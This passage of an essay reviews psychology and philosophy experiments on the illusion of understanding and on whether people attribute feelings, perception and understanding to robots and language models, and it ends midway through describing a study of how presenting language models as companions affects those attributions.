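Experiments on people give another reason to be cautious about the click of understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

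People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was moderate, at 0.49 standard deviations, according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. People overestimated their knowledge less for film plots, facts such as capital cities, and procedures such as cooking pasta.

Discovering their own ignorance explains only part of the drop in people's ratings, though. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices that participants hadn't explained. In a second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of giving an explanation. Their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who explained something. A third experiment, with 264 people,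 found the same pattern when the topics included snow, earthquakes and trade with China.

So simply rating oneself twice accounts for part of the effect, and failing to explain a zip may shake people's confidence in general. Some participants may also have misread the first rating question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, people might rate their understanding of a zip highly because they know how to use one.

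Testing what people can do avoids some of these problems. When asked to draw a bicycle, many adults who learned to ride one as children run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. People who think they know a lot about bicycles do make fewer mistakes, but the correlation is weak. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes most people's explanations of how the world works as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent.

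Watching a teacher drop a steel ball could easily produce the same illusion. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners who understand what they can observe tend to assume they also understand the mechanism behind it. Ella may watch the ball speed up, feel that it all makes sense, and still be unable to say how far it falls in 2.5 seconds. Easy access to answers can make the illusion worse, because, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, people may believe they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

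The ability can also come without the feeling. A student who doesn't yet see why a proof works can still apply the theorem correctly. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns that consciousness might still seem mysterious after scientists had a theory of it. When a proof clicks, the student normally gains new abilities, such as being able to say which step would fail if an assumption were false. One could object that the student doesn't really understand the theorem until then, but if they could already do all that, it isn't clear what they would still have to understand.

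*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, not a sensation or experience. The experiments show that a sense of insight is an unreliable guide to understanding. This fits the paper's view well, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks the classmate fails to understand because it lacks that feeling. It doesn't refute Bourget, who says that grasping a fact means experiencing the fact itself, not a feeling of having understood it, and who accepts that the feeling can be mistaken.

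### Falling bodies, colour and grief

The case for requiring experience is weakest when the lecture is about falling bodies, because it covers times, distances and speeds rather than how falling feels. Even if the classmate feels nothing, a possibility that the arguments about replacing neurons with silicon left open, it can still derive the formula, work out what happens if someone throws the ball downwards, and explain why a feather falls more slowly.

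Bourget could reply that the classmate calculates without grasping anything. But nobody thinks that a physicist stops understanding how things fall when the distances become too large to picture. Strawson considers saying that a person and a computer can both play chess but that only the person's ability is mental. Someone might prefer to say the same about physics, but the classmate would still have every ability that the teacher was trying to give her pupils.

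A lecture on colour is a mixed case. The teacher might explain that the eye has three kinds of cone cells and that a ripe tomato reflects mostly long wavelengths of light. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary knows these and all other physical facts about colour, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Bourget thinks she can know that ripe tomatoes are red but doesn't fully grasp it until she sees something red. He quotes Knut Nordby, a real scientist with no colour vision, who wrote of his own theoretical knowledge that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours."

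Nordby presumably understood the wavelengths and the cone cells better than anyone in Tom's class would, but he didn't understand how red looks. Some philosophers say that Mary gains only an ability when she leaves the room, such as the ability to recognise or imagine red. The classmate can pick out ripe tomatoes as well as Tom can. But Nordby could have done so too with an instrument that measured wavelengths, and this wouldn't have given him what he said he was missing. So if the classmate has no experiences, it can understand most of the lecture but not the part about what colours are like to see.

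In a lecture on grief, how grief feels may be most of what the teacher wants to get across. Pupils can learn that bereaved people often sleep badly and find anniversaries difficult, and the classmate can learn this just as well as Tom can. But if the class is reading a novel about a boy whose brother has died, the teacher probably hopes they will understand what the boy is going through. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that this requires putting oneself in his place and experiencing what grief is like. They quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the girl hasn't experienced love even if she knows the word.

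A reasonable requirement for understanding grief is having some experience to draw on. A person doesn't have to be grieving at the time, since a widow who has recovered can understand a friend's new loss. They probably don't have to have been bereaved either. Tom may partly understand such a loss by remembering how he felt when his dog died and imagining something much worse.

Even then, the experience might be only a cause of the understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that feeling love could be the only way to build an internal model of it, but that the understanding would be the model, not the feeling. If so, a classmate built from measurements of Tom might inherit his model of grief without ever having felt anything. It would know not to tell a grieving friend to cheer up, and it would remember the anniversary. But it is hard to see how a classmate that has never been hurt could know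 what the friend means by "it still hurts."

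## How people judge robots that behave like living things

Many people would add that nothing could hurt the robot classmate, because robots don't feel pain. In 2018, McLaughlin and Rose tested whether people still say this about a robot that behaves exactly like something that does feel pain. They asked about robot copies of a newborn baby, a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap, a plant that snaps shut on insects.

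None of the living things that the robots imitated can talk, which helped the researchers. People tend to accept what others say about their own feelings, so a robot's saying "That hurts" might have been enough to sway them. It is also easier to believe that engineers could soon imitate a baby or a koala than a fourteen-year-old.

### Jane and Jane-R

Participants read that Kymoto, a Japanese company, had built robot babies so teenagers could practise looking after a newborn. The robots had silicon chips instead of neurons. A robot cried when someone pinched it, crinkled its nose when a fly landed there, and got a moist forehead in the sun. It ran on a battery, but it also drank milk and needed its nappy changed. Someone could look after it for a full day without being able to tell it from a human baby.

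In one case, a bee stings Jane, a normal two-week-old, and Jane-R, a robot that looks and behaves like her identical twin. Participants rated the statement "Jane-R feels a sensation of pain" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), then did the same for Jane. They also answered questions about an itch, the warmth of the sun and the pressure of a hand. Similar questions about the other creatures brought the total to 32 ratings per person.

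The study recruited 100 people online and kept the 81 who answered all the comprehension questions correctly. They attributed far more sensation to the living things than to the robots, a difference of 0.76 on a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1. The kind of creature had a smaller effect (0.43), and the kind of sensation a smaller one still (0.25). Of the participants, 78% thought the story was at least possible, so the results can't be explained by people finding it absurd.

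The most surprising result is that more people thought the living flytrap had the sensations than thought the robot baby did, although the robot cries like a human baby and the plant does little except close. McLaughlin and Rose suspect people saw the plant's material as more like ours, but they say this needs testing. Some participants who agreed that the plant felt pressure may have meant only that it reacts to touch. But the robot baby reacts to touch too, so this loose use of "felt" alone can't explain the difference.

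Some features of the experiment may have widened the gap between ratings of robots and living things. Participants always rated a robot just before its living twin, which drew attention to the contrast. The story also presents the robot baby as a very good imitation, with a mechanism that turns milk into something that looks and smells like faeces, so participants could easily decide that its crying was imitation too.

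Participants also learned that the robots were very different from the originals on the inside, so Jane-R is at best a behavioural duplicate of Jane. Someone who thinks Jane-R feels nothing could still believe that a neuron-level replica of Jane would feel the sting.

### Giving it more thought

In their second study, McLaughlin and Rose tested whether people might have dismissed the robots without thinking. They used the same cases but added the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers wanted to know whether people who resist the obvious answer would also see less difference between the robots and the living things.

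Of 200 participants, 170 passed the comprehension questions. On the whole, those who solved all three puzzles were less willing than the others to attribute sensations to the robots. The effect was tiny (0.017 on the same scale) and varied with the kind of creature. The study is therefore weak evidence that careful thinkers attribute less sensation to robots, but it does count against the idea that a little reflection would close the gap.

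Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Rob Goldberg and Shaun Nichols propose that simple features such as eyes, distinctive movements and responsive behaviour automatically incline us to attribute a wide range of mental states to a thing, although slower thinking can then override this inclination. A well-known film from 1944 produces the same reaction with only two triangles and a circle moving around a screen.

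McLaughlin and Rose find this plausible, but they suggest that slower thinking may override only part of the reaction. Knowing that a robot is made of silicon and steel might stop us from attributing pain to it, but not beliefs or intentions. They admit they can't be sure their participants reasoned this way, and they asked only about sensations.

### Two kinds of mental state

Other researchers had already found that people separate thinking from feeling. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* describes a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. More than 1,200 people compared pairs of characters and said, for example, whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. The characters included people at different stages of life, some animals, a dead person, God and a robot.

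The researchers then looked for abilities that tended to go together. Characters that people thought could feel hunger and fear also tended to be rated as able to feel pain and pleasure. The researchers called this group *experience*. A second group, *agency*, included thought, memory, planning and recognition. According to Econlib (2017), experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%. The robot scored almost zero on experience. The percentages depend on which characters and abilities the researchers chose, so they don't measure how much people care about feeling compared with thinking.

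People credited God, like the robot, with some mental abilities but not others. They said God could think, remember and plan, but not feel pleasure, pain or fear. When the researchers later asked about Google, the answers followed the same pattern, Scientific American reports.

Later studies found a more complicated division. Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate one thing, such as a beetle or a robot, on many abilities. The answers fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Body covered states such as hunger, pain and fear, and heart covered social feelings such as pride and embarrassment. Mind included remembering and choosing, but also seeing, which many philosophers would count as an experience. Bertram Malle found much the same three groups with a larger set of questions.

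### A company that eats a burrito

The 2007 result is hard to interpret because people may imagine a robot that doesn't behave as we do. If they picture a machine that never flinches, they may deny that it feels pain because of how it behaves, whether or not they think its material matters.

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, found the same problem in experiments on companies. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had shown that people find it natural to say a company believes or intends something, but odd to say it is in pain. Knobe and Prinz took this as a sign that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies.

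Sytsma and Machery repeated the test with 51 students, who rated sentences from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). "Acme Corporation believes that its profit margin will soon increase" scored 5.8 on average, and the sentence in which the company feels excruciating pain scored 1.6. They gave another 22 students sentences about what the company does. A sentence about suing another firm scored 6.2, but "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2.

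People know that a company can't do many of the things a person does, such as cry or laugh, and that alone may make them refuse to say that it feels joy. Sytsma and Machery concluded that researchers should compare things described as alike in both behaviour and functional organisation. The Kymoto story describes Jane-R and Jane as behaving identically, but it doesn't describe them as alike in functional organisation.

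Knobe and Prinz also asked about a chair that a sorceress has given a mind. The chair thinks, plans and complains when nobody carries out its requests. When asked whether it could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the company. The story largely gives away the answer by stating that the chair has a mind, but the result suggests that people don't think feelings strictly require a biological body.

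### Changing the body or the brain

Jane-R differs from Jane both in her body and in what controls it. In experiments published in 2010, Bryce Huebner varied the two separately. Participants read about one of four beings: a human with an ordinary brain, a human with a computer processor instead, a robot with a human brain, or a robot with a processor. They said whether they agreed that the being had certain mental states.

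In the first experiment, 95 people judged whether the being believed that two plus two is four and whether it felt pain. Their answers about belief didn't differ significantly between the four beings. People agreed significantly more often that the ordinary human felt pain than that any of the other three did, and their answers about pain didn't differ significantly between those three.

But people were divided on whether the mixed cases felt pain. Of the 25 who read about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that it felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Of the 23 who read about the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither. McLaughlin and Rose cite Huebner as evidence that people would attribute feelings to a steel body with a human brain in it, but these answers about pain give that view little support.

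In the second experiment, 109 people judged whether the being believed that triangles have three sides and whether it felt happy when it got what it wanted. Ratings for belief again did not differ significantly between the four beings. For happiness, the ordinary human scored significantly higher than either being with a processor, but not significantly higher than the robot with a human brain.

Among the 28 people who judged the robot with a processor, the answers about happiness didn't differ significantly from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and neither. Many people seem to have been unsure, or to have disagreed with one another. Scientific American's summary, that participants were willing to attribute the belief to the robot but not the happiness, is therefore too strong.

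Huebner's figures show that people attributed beliefs more readily than pain or happiness. It is less clear from them that brains and bodies matter for feelings but not for beliefs, because changing the body or brain did not affect answers about feelings significantly more than answers about beliefs in either experiment. With about 25 people per case, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference.

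### Jimmy and the coloured boxes

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, argue that ordinary people don't group seeing red with feeling pain, although philosophers usually treat both as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness. If people simply thought that robots have no experiences, they would deny that a robot sees red as firmly as they deny that it feels pain.

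Their robot, Jimmy, is much simpler than the silicon classmate. It has a video camera, wheels and two arms for grasping things. In one story it picks out a box of the right colour, and in another it avoids something that would hurt a person. People were asked whether Jimmy saw red and whether it felt pain, and they answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). According to Reuter, people without philosophical training gave an average of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. People with a background in philosophy were much more doubtful that it saw red, giving an average of 3.48.

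Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people's willingness to attribute a state to a robot depends on whether the state is pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later argued instead that people think of colours and pains as outside the mind. On this explanation, people think that red is on the box, where the robot Jimmy's camera can detect it, but that there is no pain in a metal arm for Jimmy to feel.

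There is some evidence that people think of pain as something in the body. Reuter describes an experiment in which participants were asked about a soldier who is badly injured but notices nothing until the battle is over. About 70% said the soldier had a pain during the battle but didn't feel it. The rest said there was no pain. Many philosophers would side with the minority, because they think a pain is just a feeling.

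### Whether Jimmy really sees

The obvious objection to the Jimmy result is that people use "see" loosely. People say a supermarket door "sees" customers coming, though nobody thinks it has visual experiences. McLaughlin and Rose think a butterfly can see yellow without experiencing anything, and they suspect that participants took Jimmy to see red in the same sense. If so, the experiment compares a feeling with mere detection, and people might still think Jimmy experiences nothing.

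Sytsma and Machery replied that if "sees red" had two meanings, participants should have split between them, and they didn't. The reply is weak because a story about a robot sorting boxes could lead nearly everyone to the same meaning.

Sytsma and Ozdemir later asked directly whether Jimmy *experienced* red, and the average answer didn't differ significantly from before. But Reuter also reports a study of everyday language which found that people don't normally use "experience" in the philosophers' sense, so participants may have taken the new question to be about detection too. Peressini raises a more basic worry in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which is that such questions may make sense to people only if they already think robots can have experiences.

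Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested a related objection, that people might say the robot Jimmy saw the colour because they had no other way to say that it had processed colour information. They let participants choose from a list that included "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "saw green" for Jimmy, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate who did the same task.

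In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma points out that the figure for Timmy is suspicious. Timmy had just picked out a green box, but 43% of people didn't say he saw green, and half didn't say he detected it. If the list made people reluctant to say that a human could see, it would probably do the same for a robot.

Sytsma ran four more studies to find out what was wrong with the list. The first repeated the test with 90 people and a blue box, and 42% said Jimmy saw blue. In the second, with 100 people, he replaced "saw blue" with "saw the blue box", to match the other statements, and slightly more than half chose it. In the third, with 85 people, he moved that statement to the top of the list, and the figure rose again. In the fourth, 127 people chose from a list without "detected", and significantly more than half of those judging Jimmy said it saw the box.

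Taking "detected" off the list doesn't seem to bring back the original problem, because participants in the fourth study could still say that Jimmy had located or identified the box. A majority had also said that Jimmy saw it in the third study, when "detected" was available. Based on Sytsma's studies, people are probably comfortable saying that a simple robot sees, but the studies don't show whether those people think that seeing a blue box is like anything for Jimmy.

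Sytsma and Machery also gave people the three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, and their scores were unrelated to whether they said that Jimmy, the robot, saw blue. In another version, the story was printed so badly that people had to read it slowly, and most still said that Jimmy saw. So there is no sign that thinking harder makes people take back the claim that a robot sees.

### Aware, but perhaps not conscious

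Awareness may lie somewhere between detecting a box and feeling a sting. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four experiments in which 719 people in the UK read about humans and machines that responded to their surroundings with low, medium or high sensitivity. In Tom's classroom, for instance, a robot that steps round a school bag is more sensitive in this sense than one that walks into it.

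People rated how aware the human or machine was in the first experiment, and how conscious it was in the second. Awareness ratings rose with sensitivity for machines as well as humans. In the third experiment, people rated both awareness and consciousness, and at the highest level of sensitivity they rated machines as less aware than humans. The fourth experiment paired the awareness question with one unrelated to the mind, to check whether any second question would have the same effect.

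The paper concludes that people judge awareness by behaviour unless consciousness comes up, when they start to reserve some quality for humans. Asking about consciousness may instead change what people think the question about awareness means. On its own, "aware" can mean little more than responsive, but participants who see "conscious" beside it may assume that the researchers mean something deeper by both words.

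If the same thing happens with understanding, the results of a poll of Tom's classmates would depend on which questions it included. Suppose half the class is asked only whether the copy understood the lesson, and the other half is also asked whether it is conscious. The second group might give the copy less credit for understanding, though both groups had watched it answer the same questions. McLaughlin and Rose's participants may have reacted to a similar contrast, since they judged each robot alongside something alive.

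"Conscious" would be a poor word to use in a school poll because children rarely say it. Reuter reports that in a database of tens of thousands of conversations involving children and adolescents, children used "angry" 718 times and "conscious" only once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story. Adults use the word more, but often just to mean awake.

### Future machines and present ones

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes five experiments in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined interacting with future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functionality. These systems were closer to the silicon classmate than Jimmy, which could not pass for a human, or the Kymoto robots, which could pass only for beings that can't speak. On average, participants attributed very low levels of consciousness to the imagined systems.

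Huebner's participants were less firm about his robots, perhaps partly because the questions were different. Someone can find it natural to say that a lifelike robot feels happy when it gets what it wants, but still say no when asked outright whether it has subjective experiences.

An average can also hide the views of a sizeable minority. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) surveyed the American public in 2021 and 2023 and collected 3,500 responses in total. In 2023, one in five US adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient.

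Experts are more open to the possibility of future digital minds. In an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the researcher Lucius Caviola discusses a survey of experts that he carried out with Brad Saad. The experts gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will create them. Caviola found these estimates surprisingly high and thought most other people would be even more surprised.

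What people say about a machine's mind may not match how they treat it. PRISM also mentions experiments with economic games in which people refused to "harm" an AI even though they said it wasn't conscious. A student who used Flynn as a therapist, for example, may not have believed that it had a mind.

### Copies made of flesh

People have doubts about copies even when the copy is made of the same stuff as the original. Reuter describes a study in which children aged six to eight saw a machine that appeared to duplicate a hamster. All of them thought the original hamster knew their name, but about half didn't think the duplicate did.

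Forstmann and Burgmer tried a similar test on adults, who read that the duplicate was 100% identical to the original. The adults rated whether each hamster had physical features, such as a scar, and mental ones, such as knowing when it was time to eat or being afraid of a laboratory intern. On a seven-point scale, the duplicate scored 1.15 points lower than the original on the mental features. Its average was still above the midpoint, so the adults were less sure that the duplicate had these features but, on average, still leaned towards thinking it did.

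A child who says that the copy doesn't know her name may have a good reason, since the copy has never met her. Davidson said much the same about Swampman, who can't recognise friends he has never seen. Similarly, Mike frightened the original hamster, not the duplicate. These answers may therefore be more about whether a copy can inherit a past than about whether it has a mind.

Feeling pain doesn't require a past, though. Sytsma and Snater asked people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and made an exact physical duplicate. The statement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured scored only 4.25 out of 7, and the one that it would have dreams scored 3.98. Participants had been told that the scan couldn't capture a soul or any other non-physical part of a person, which gave anyone who believes in souls a reason to rate the duplicate lower. So some people would doubt a copy of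 Tom whether the workshop made it from silicon or living cells.

### From thinking and feeling to understanding

None of the questions quoted from these experiments contains the word "understand", so to guess what people would say about the silicon classmate, we have to decide whether they would treat understanding more like believing and remembering or more like feeling pain.

Understanding a lesson on falling bodies seems more like believing and remembering. Tom shows he understands by working out a distance, explaining an average and saying what would change if gravity were half as strong. If people are willing to say a robot believes that triangles have three sides, many should also be willing to say it understands why a ball falls further in each second than in the one before.

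Pain is the closer comparison for the lesson on grief. Someone who doubts that Jane-R feels a bee sting will probably also doubt that the classmate knows what a bereaved boy is going through. The same pupils might therefore be more willing to say that the classmate understood the physics lesson than the one on grief, even if it did equally well in both.

The comparison with belief may still overstate how readily people would say that the robot classmate understood the lecture, because Huebner chose beliefs that take very little understanding. Ella, who memorised the results on the board, believes that a ball falls 44.1 metres in three seconds, but she can't say why. People may think of a robot's beliefs as they think of Ella's, as facts it has stored and can repeat. They could then agree that the classmate believes everything the teacher said but deny that it understood any of it.

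An experiment could check this by asking people about the two pupils from the physics class and a robot version of each. If participants said that the robot Tom understood and the robot Ella didn't, they would be judging robots by the same standard as children. If they said that neither robot understood, they would be applying an additional requirement to the robots.

People's judgments about a neuron-level replica are harder to test. The Kymoto robots, Jimmy and Huebner's beings with processors are not replicas of this kind. McLaughlin and Rose say it would be valuable to know whether people think material matters only because it affects how a thing's inner states work together. They left the question for another occasion, partly because they expected the test to be hard to write. Participants with no training in philosophy would have to grasp what a functional duplicate is, and the researchers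 knew from teaching undergraduates how difficult that is to explain.

Their own results can't show how people would judge a replica, because Jane-R's insides are organised differently from a baby's and she also has chips where Jane has neurons. Some participants may have denied that she felt the sting because of how she is organised, and they might change their minds about a replica. Others may have denied it because of the chips, which a replica has too.

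## How the description of a machine changes the judgement

McLaughlin and Rose told people about the robot baby's chips and battery as well as its crying. People might have been readier to say that the bee sting hurt the same robot if the story had left out the chips. If so, some of the disagreement about the silicon classmate could come from the descriptions people hear.

### What makes something seem like an agent

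In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) propose that eyes, movement and responsive behaviour automatically incline people to see a mind. On their *agency model*, these cues first lead people to see the thing as an agent, meaning only that it responds to its surroundings and starts its own actions. A frog is an agent in this sense, though people don't generally think it weighs up reasons. Seeing something as an agent then inclines people to think it has feelings.

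Adleberg explains that, according to the model, seeing something as an agent is enough to produce the inclination, and people who don't see it that way won't have the inclination.

Arico and his co-authors tested the model by giving participants two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of a thing with a property, such as an insect with "feels pain". Participants attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70% of trials, to plants in 10%, and to vehicles in 6%. They took longer to reject these feelings for insects than for vehicles, as if they first had to overcome an inclination to accept them.

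But people already know that insects are animals and cars aren't, so they may have relied on that rather than on the cues. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) also reports that people were slow to deny feelings to plants, although plants have no eyes and hardly seem to move. Perhaps people hesitate to deny feelings to any living thing.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 film of moving shapes is better evidence that cues matter, because nobody believes that triangles have feelings. Of the 34 people who wrote descriptions of the film, 33 described the shapes as if they were living beings. The other used geometric terms but called a triangle "he" near the end. People don't usually describe shapes as living beings when the shapes move in a straight line at a constant speed. Adleberg also describes an experiment by Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres, who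 replaced each shape with a group of shapes that moved together. People counted each group as one character, so an agent doesn't have to be a single object.

Robots are harder for the model to explain. Many have cameras that look like eyes, move around and respond to people, yet people say robots feel almost nothing. Adleberg argues that general knowledge about robots stops people from attributing feelings to them. If she met R2-D2, the beeping robot from *Star Wars*, in a coffee shop, she would feel inclined to treat it as an agent, then remember that robots are mechanisms. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably think it was conscious. This is plausible but very hard to test, since almost everyone has heard of robots.

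### Explaining behaviour by its parts

Adleberg thinks that people see something as an agent when they have no other way to explain what it does. A mechanistic description gives them another way by showing how the parts cause the behaviour, so she expects such descriptions to make people less willing to attribute a mind. She thinks this is why the Chinese room seems not to understand anything.

The evidence she had in 2013 was indirect. In a 2007 study, Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran gave people stories that explained a character's decisions either by processes in the brain or by thoughts, desires and plans. People who read about brain processes were less likely to say that the character had free will and was morally responsible. One participant wrote that "it was the chemical reaction that did it". But the study didn't measure whether people thought the character was conscious,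 and someone without free will could still have conscious experiences, such as a headache.

Anthony Jack and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about either other people's mental states or physical mechanisms. In one physical problem, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes, so the flare, which keeps its forward speed, lands in front. Each kind of thinking went with more activity in one set of brain regions and less in the other kind's set, which fits the idea that the two compete. However, participants never had to think about the same thing in both ways, as a dentist does when she considers which nerve she is about to touch and how much it will hurt.

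Adleberg suggested a more direct test but didn't run it. Everyone would read the same mechanistic description of a system such as the Chinese room, but half would see pictures of the man inside looking up rules, and the other half would see the room from outside as it talked with Chinese speakers. She predicted that the first group would be less willing to say that the system had conscious states.

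### A machine that always does the same thing

Björnsson and Shepherd came closer to testing the idea on a machine by asking people to imagine a humanoid that behaves almost exactly like a human and fits into society with little trouble. Some participants read that its internal mechanisms work deterministically, so that the same inputs would always lead to the same behaviour. Others read that the mechanisms work indeterministically, so that the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the humanoid probably had a conscious mental life, including seeing colours, feeling emotions and making decisions.

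The deterministic humanoid scored 2.54 on average and the indeterministic one 4.17. To check whether people were only denying that a deterministic machine makes decisions, the researchers removed decisions from the question and asked 79 new people. The averages were 2.71 and 3.98. In a third study the gap was smaller (3.08 and 3.71) but still significant.

Björnsson and Shepherd also tried a different pair of descriptions. In one, scientists who know all the humanoid's mechanisms can predict what it will do and often get it to do what they want. In the other, they know the mechanisms just as well but can't predict or steer it. Björnsson and Shepherd expected the controllable humanoid to seem less conscious, but they found no significant difference in either of the studies that used these descriptions. In the third study, the controllable humanoid scored slightly higher, at 3.56 against 3.38.

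Mentioning mechanisms can't explain why the ratings differed in the first study, because all four descriptions mentioned the mechanisms that control the humanoid's behaviour. The difference came from whether the machine would do the same thing every time. It is unclear whether determinism lowered the ratings or indeterminism raised them, because nobody read a description that left this open. In both studies, the average ratings for the controllable and uncontrollable humanoids fell between the other two, so both effects may have occurred.

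People in the third study also gave the deterministic humanoid lower ratings for free will (1.96 against 3.38) and for deliberating and making choices (2.33 against 4.06). Björnsson and Shepherd think that judgements like these probably explain the lower ratings for consciousness, but their analysis couldn't show which judgements mattered. Some participants may simply have pictured something crude, like a recording. If someone could replay the lesson on the seasons exactly, a deterministic classmate would ask about January every time. For all anyone knows, Tom would also repeat himself, even though doing so sounds mindless.

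### Irony or misunderstanding

Suppose the teacher drops the steel ball on her own foot and one of the pupils says, "Beautifully done." The class would laugh if Tom said it, but if the robot did, some of them might wonder whether it had noticed what happened.

*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) reports a difference of this kind. The researchers showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written exchanges. In one example, a speaker says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other replies "You ate so healthily!" Thirty participants believed that both speakers were human, and 29 believed that the replies came from an AI companion. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the exchanges, and both groups read the same replies.

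Afterwards, participants said how they had interpreted the replies whose literal meaning didn't fit. Those who thought a human was replying chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times. Those who thought it was an AI chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times. Each person judged 40 ironic replies, and misunderstanding accounted for about 15% of all judgements in the first group and 39% in the second. Irony was still the most common choice in both groups. When people did choose irony, the human or AI label made no significant difference to whether they found the reply humorous or sarcastic.

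This experiment comes closer to the question about the classmate than any other on how people respond to machines. If the reply about healthy eating is ironic, the speaker must have noticed the fried chicken, but if it is a misunderstanding, the speaker missed the point. People can therefore take the same words as evidence for or against understanding, depending on who they think said them.

Taking the label into account can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because chatbots do sometimes miss the point. Rao and colleagues also suggest that some scripted replies may have sounded unnatural, and that participants who thought a human was speaking were too polite to call them misunderstandings. But the silicon classmate misunderstands things exactly as often as Tom does, and anyone who knew that would have no reason to take its joke as a mistake.

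The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity. Between about half a second and a second after the key word, ironic replies produced a stronger signal than literal ones. This signal is associated with working out what a speaker really means. The difference was 0.62 microvolts for human replies and 0.35 for AI replies. Rao and colleagues think people made less effort to find an intention behind the AI's words. However, the difference was also smaller for participants who trusted AI more, and the researchers think this was because those participants found the irony easier to follow. If a smaller difference can mean either, it is not much evidence of whether people thought the AI meant what it said. Participants' answers about irony and misunderstanding are better evidence.

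### When nobody knows which is the machine

In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The judge isn't told which is which, so a label can't influence the answer. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a series of these tests by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen.

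Judges had five minutes to talk to a person and a machine, and then picked which one was the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to play an introverted young person who knew a lot of internet slang, judges picked it 73% of the time. When the researchers told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test, the figure fell to 36%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time when it had a character to play.

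Playing the character doubled GPT-4.5's chance of passing for a person. It was the same model either way, so what it could understand presumably didn't change much.

Most judges made small talk. They tended to think they were talking to a person if the replies were informal, contained small spelling mistakes or showed ignorance of some subject. Explaining the seasons perfectly would not help Tom pass such a test.

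If judges exchanged messages with Tom and the silicon classmate, a perfect copy, they could only guess, and would pick the classmate as the human about half the time. GPT-4.5 scored 73% because it fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did, which doesn't make it a closer copy of a human being than the classmate is.

The judges also weren't asked whether the machine understood them. Someone who mistakes a machine for a person will probably assume it understands what an ordinary person would, but might change their mind after learning it was a machine. The irony experiment suggests that at least some people would.

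### Machine, tool or companion

In these Turing tests, the character changed what the model wrote, so the judges reacted to different conversations. A fairer comparison keeps the system the same and changes only what people hear about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with the language models people already use.

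In November 2024, researchers divided 470 American adults without specialist knowledge into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, and the fourth watched no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought language models had each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

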